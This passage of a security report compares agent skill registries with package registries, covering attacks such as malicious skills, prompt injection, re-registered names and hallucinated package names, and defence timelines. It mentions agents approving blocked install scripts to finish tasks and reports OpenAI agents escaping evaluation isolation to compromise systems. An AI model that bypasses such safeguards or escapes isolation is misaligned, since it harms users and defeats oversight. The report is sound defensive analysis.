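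GitHub has also made stolen accounts and keys less useful. In May, it began letting maintainers require a person to approve each npm release with two-factor login before it becomes public. In June, it began blocking high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. Around January 2027, it is due to stop allowing direct publishing with the keys that let automated systems skip two-factor login.

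| Problem | Attack known | Defence exists | Defence on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike names | 2016 | Check for similar names: 2017 | npm: partly, from 2017 |
| Internal names on a public registry | 2021 | Scoped names: by 2015 | No general default |
| New content under an old name and version | 2016 | Lockfiles with hashes: 2016 | npm: 2017; Go, including first installations: 2019 |
| Stolen publishing accounts | By 2018 | Two-factor login: 2017 on npm | npm: most-used packages, 2022; PyPI: 2024 |
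| Worms that use install scripts | March 2016 | Setting to turn scripts off: before 2016 | pnpm: January 2025; npm: July 2026 |

### What skill registries copied

The people who built skill registries could study this history, but they mostly copied the convenient parts of package registries, such as search, download counts and one-command installation. They were less consistent in copying the security protections that package registries added later.

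| Repair | Package registries | Skill registries, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring deleted names | Uneven | Some names become free after a fixed period; others depend on GitHub's rules |
| Fixed versions | npm never allows a version number to be reused | A version is usually whatever the repository's main branch contains |
| Hashes in lockfiles | Standard in npm, Go and Cargo | Rare, even where the registry has already computed the hashes |
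| Publishing keys limited to one package | PyPI since 2019, npm since 2022 | Often one lasting key for the whole account |
| Trusted publishing and attestations | PyPI and npm | Mostly absent; sometimes available for plugins but not for skills |
| Withdrawing one bad version without banning its author | Usual | Several registries hide all of an author's skills at once |

These gaps are worse in combination. Suppose an author deletes a skill, and the registry releases its name after 90 days. An attacker can then register the name and publish a skill with the old version number. The registry normally refuses to replace an existing version, but it may enforce this rule by internal record rather than by name, and the new skill has a new record. If so, a user whose lockfile contains only the name and version receives the attacker's files. Including a hash in the lockfile or permanently retiring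 the name would prevent this.

Publishing keys are another easy target. Publishers often store a single key for the whole account as plain text in their home directory, with no expiry date and no two-factor check at publication. Shai-Hulud and its variants search for this kind of file. A worm that found one could publish a new version of every skill the key's owner maintains.

Most of these fixes need no new research. A registry that already computes a hash for each file only has to pass it to the installer, which must save it and compare it next time. Retiring a name permanently takes even less work, though it may annoy an honest author who wants the name back.

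### One skill, several package managers

A skill registry also inherits the problems of every package manager its skills use. Some skill formats let an author list the software that the installer should fetch. In simplified form, a skill for making reports might include:

```
install:
  - kind: node
    package: chart-maker
  - kind: uv
    package: table-reader
  - kind: brew
    formula: image-tools
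```

Installing this skill starts npm or a similar tool for the first item, uv for the second, and Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, for the third. The user approves one skill, but each tool follows its own rules on names, versions and code that runs during installation. A misspelt name, a hijacked account or a malicious install script in any of them can harm the user.

The developers of an installer may turn off npm's install scripts but forget that a Python package can also run code when it is built. They often fix npm first and the other package managers months later. A scanner may check whether the package name "table-reader" sounds reasonable for a report skill without examining the package itself.

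Some installers try npm or PyPI when they can't find a name in the skill registry. An attacker can register the missing name there, much as Birsan registered companies' internal names. Language models make another version of this attack possible because they sometimes invent plausible package names when they write scripts. Attackers collect and register these names.

npm 12 should prevent some of this harm, but an agent may undo the protection. If a package fails because npm skipped its script, an agent that is trying to finish a task could simply approve the script, just as agents try another command when a rule blocks the first. The approval would need to come from the user, through a control that the agent can't change.

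Agents also install packages often. Using data from computers at dozens of organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products and its sample may not be representative, but even a much lower number would be more than most people could review.

A skill registry therefore needs all the protections of a package registry, but even those can't show whether the instructions in SKILL.md are safe to follow.

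## Comparing the delays: are defences for agents arriving faster?

Most of the older protections took years to reach ordinary users. Whether agents are doing better depends on which delay one measures, so the comparison below uses three intervals:

- Adoption to attack runs from wide use of a technology to the first public attack on it.
- Attack to defence runs from that attack to a defence that people could actually use.
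- Defence to default runs from the usable defence to the date when people had it without asking.

This comparison counts a published demonstration or worked description as an attack. If researchers told a vendor privately and the fix came before publication, the delay is measured from the private report. A usable defence has to stop the usual form of the attack. Word's 1997 macro warning doesn't qualify, because users kept clicking through it. For agents, the comparison uses launch dates in place of dates of wide adoption. The ages of open cases are as of 5 December 2026.

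| Problem and protection | Adoption to attack | Attack to defence | Defence to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked memory in C: StackGuard and later defences | None: described in 1972, before C spread | 26 years (to 1998) | 6 years (to 2004, partial) |
| Office macros: block on files from the internet | Not dated | 21 years (1994 to 2016) | 6 years (to 2022) |
| SQL injection: parameterised queries | Not dated | None: published together in 1998 | About 12 years or more, with no single date |
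| Install scripts: only approved ones run | Not dated | None: a setting existed before 2016 | 10 years (npm, 2026) |
| Changed content under an old version: hashes in lockfiles | Not dated | Under a year (2016) | Up to 14 months (npm, 2017) |
| Harmful skills: registry scanning | 8 days (October 2025) | 3½ months (to February 2026) | None: ClawHub scanned every new skill |
| Project settings that run commands: consent first | Under 7 months (2025) | 19 to 61 days in Claude Code | None: same releases, though new bypasses appeared until at least March 2026 |
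| Substituted plugins: verified pins | Not dated | Under 3 weeks in Claude Code, about 10 weeks at most in Codex | None in those two; open in Copilot and Gemini CLI at last report, about 6 months |
| Skills with the user's full access: sandbox | 8 days (October 2025) | None: Claude's web version already had one | Open in four of six runtimes at last report, 13 months |
| Prompt injection: separation of instructions from data | None: named in 2022, before agents were common | Open, about 4 years | Open |

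For the agent defences that have arrived, the delays were much shorter than most of the older ones. Thirteen months after each older attack became known, none of the five protections was on by default, although hashed lockfiles followed a month later. Agents already have three of their protections, at least in some products.

The delays depend more on how much a repair disrupts users' work than on the decade. Hashes in lockfiles disrupted nobody's work, and npm turned them on quickly. Blocking macros and install scripts did disrupt work, and became the default six and ten years after the defences existed. The agent repairs that vendors have finished also require little from users. A registry scans in the background, and checking a pin takes one extra line of code. Sandboxes disrupt more work, and most of the runtimes in Zhong and colleagues' September comparison still left them off.

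### How far to trust the dates

Several of the start dates could reasonably be different. Counting from the Morris worm of 1988 would shorten the wait for a defence against unchecked memory from 26 years to nine. Counting from Koi's disclosure of ClawHavoc would shorten the wait for registry scanning from three and a half months to six days.

Whether a defence is "usable" is also a judgement, and it especially affects the scanning row. In Ji and colleagues' tests, disguised malicious skills usually got past the scanners. Someone who rejects Word's warning as a defence could reject scanning for the same reason, which would leave that row open at 13 months.

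The choice of cases probably makes the past look slower than it was. People remember macros and SQL injection because they caused trouble for so long, and they forget old flaws that vendors fixed within weeks. The agent rows include small, recent flaws that histories written in 2040 may leave out. The agent cases are also too recent to show long delays, since a problem that became public 13 months ago can't yet have gone ten years without a default.

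### Whether attackers moved faster

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that attackers advanced as far with agent skills in three months as they had in years on other platforms. They divide an attack into six phases: exploring the machine, stealing credentials, running code, evading detection, sending data out and causing harm. The median malicious skill in their set of 157 covered three phases, which they say took sophisticated Android malware years to achieve. They also graded the skills by sophistication and put 77.7% at the middle of three levels. They compare this to browser extensions around 2012, about two years before advanced attackers began to target extensions at scale.

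Neither comparison uses the same measure for both periods. Each cites a single earlier paper, and the researchers did not apply their phases to Android malware or their levels to the 2012 extensions. The middle level is also very broad, since one undocumented feature is enough to put a skill there. Over half of the malicious skills share one publisher's template, so the median mostly reflects that publisher's skills.

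Their explanation for the breadth is more convincing than the comparison. A skill starts with the user's own access, so its author doesn't have to find a flaw or gain extra privileges, and even a beginner's first attempt can cover several phases. The researchers also found no trend in sophistication across registry entries, and they take this as a sign that the attackers differed from one another rather than improved over time. Attackers seem to have used methods they already knew and met little resistance, so defenders still had no quiet period in which to prepare.

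### Whether the specification is at fault

Li and colleagues trace the most severe threats to the skills specification. Their main concerns are that it sets no boundary between instructions and data, lets a single approval last, and doesn't make declarations binding. They conclude that incremental fixes alone can't solve any of these problems. Only one of the seven incidents they analyse, the Claude Code configuration flaws, came from a defect in one product. That proportion is weak evidence because they deliberately chose incidents specific to skills and excluded general agent flaws.

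The table supports a narrower version of Li and colleagues' argument. Vendors have made the quick repairs within single products, and the oldest open problem concerns how models read text. But much of the remaining work doesn't need a new specification. Their paper lists measures people could adopt now, including signatures from verified publishers, locked dependencies, and checksums on an agent's memory and configuration files.

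They say other reforms do need a change to the standard. These include a binding list of the files and addresses a skill uses, an approval tied to a hash of the skill's content, and a way to recall copies.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Several papers compare agents with older computer systems and find that most of the protections agents lack are well known. *Ring-0 by Default*, from October 2026, is the most systematic. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's core has full control of the machine. Li, Huang and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. They did not count a rule as enforced if it relied on the model to follow it.

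The paper lists 11 mechanisms that work in agents essentially as they do in an operating system, 26 that exist without reliable protection, 14 that work differently, and 65 that are missing. Four of the seven packaging mechanisms are missing: resolving dependencies between skills, signing, a list of permissions, and clean removal. Agents have packages, registries and version control, but the paper rates their registries and version control as weak.

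The verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest on the researchers' own analysis. They tested 25 others in experiments with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which led them to change two verdicts from "missing" to "present but unreliable". The total of 65 also doesn't measure danger, because a missing crash report counts as much as a missing signature, and the computer's operating system still protects the agent's processes to some extent.

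*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with eight parts of OpenClaw-style agents and matches each to an older component, such as skills to installed applications and memory notes to a file system. It compares these agents to early personal computers, which also had many functions before they had strong isolation.

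They used the mapping to design 406 attack tasks, which they ran on OpenClaw and two related platforms with five models. They planted marked credentials and checked whether the marks appeared in places such as messages, memory files or logs. The overall attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on the platform and model. Malicious plugins that ran inside the agent's process succeeded every time on platforms without extra hardening, regardless of the model.

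*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks and identifies which of five established security principles each one violated. All eleven let information flow where it should not have. The paper argues that known principles, properly applied, could have prevented these attacks, but it describes obstacles to applying them. For example, a browser can identify the web address a script came from, whereas an agent often can't establish who wrote an instruction.

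The comparison with operating systems has other limits. Steinder and Franke (2026), of IBM, note in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that operating systems are built on the assumption that a program will behave the same way each time it gets the same input, which an agent may not do. An agent also acts on the outside world, and no operating system can take back an email or reverse a payment.

Li, Huang and colleagues name five problems to which existing defences don't transfer directly. An agent writes its own activity log, trusts saved sessions when it resumes them, and relies on a clock that other text can override. Its tools report errors in prose that can influence its next step. Its tokens cost money, so an attacker who exhausts them causes a financial loss. Package signing could carry over to skills with few changes, but an audit log won't be useful until someone finds a place to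 keep it that the agent can't edit.

### Reasons to expect faster repair

Many of the remedies already exist. The designers of skill registries can copy lockfiles, permanent names and short-lived publishing keys from package managers. But existing remedies save time only if designers look for them. Claude Code, for example, ran Git before showing its trust prompt years after the same flaw had become public in other editors.

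A few companies make the main runtimes, so one repair can protect many people. SQL injection had to be fixed separately in each website's code, whereas Anthropic fixed the three flaws Check Point reported by making three changes to one product. But users also depend on each company's willingness to act. Google declined to fix the pinning flaw in Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

Automatic updates can shorten the last step by bringing a corrected plugin to people who never heard of the problem, while many JavaScript developers are still waiting for a version of Node.js that includes npm's new default. However, automatic updates deliver harmful changes just as quickly.

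AI also makes it easier to search for harmful skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues processed 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server, with GPT-5.2 helping to find suspicious instructions, although two people still had to review every skill that behaved suspiciously. There is less evidence that AI helps repair unsafe skills. TRUSS, which rewrites them, at best halved the share of attacks that succeeded. Attackers can use AI too. Cherny asked Claude Code where to put the harmful function in the GIF skill.

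### Reasons to expect slower repair

No defence fully prevents prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture is unproven, but attackers have repeatedly beaten such defences, first in image recognition and then in language models.

Protection therefore has to come largely from limits outside the model, and those limits must hold even if the agent tries to bypass them. The same paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

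Convenience is another obstacle to defending agents, because people adopt them to avoid doing things step by step. Niu and colleagues tested SeClaw, a hardened relative of OpenClaw, and found that attack success with GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. Part of the improvement came from removing features, including the loader for plugins bundled with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, so the hardening added almost no protection. But strong limits don't have to drive users away, since Codex and Cursor both turn their sandboxes on by default.

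Companies show the same preference in what they standardise. Steinder and Franke estimate that POSIX, which lets programs run on different versions of Unix, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, each took about a decade to settle. They place agents in the experimental phase before such agreement, and give as an example that skills don't transfer between runtimes. That example is out of date, because Li and colleagues report that several dozen products have adopted the skills format. A common plugin format followed in August 2026. Companies agreed on how to share extensions in less than a year, but they left permissions and sandboxing out of the plugin format.

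Skills are also plain files that people copy. In the July campaign on skills.sh, the same harmful installation instructions appeared in seven locations, and copies survived after the platforms removed the originals. Some skills depend on text that their authors don't control. According to Li and colleagues, AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about one in eight, refer to outside instructions that could change.

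Nobody can find and correct every copy of a skill, so the companies that make runtimes would have to agree on a shared list of skills to block.
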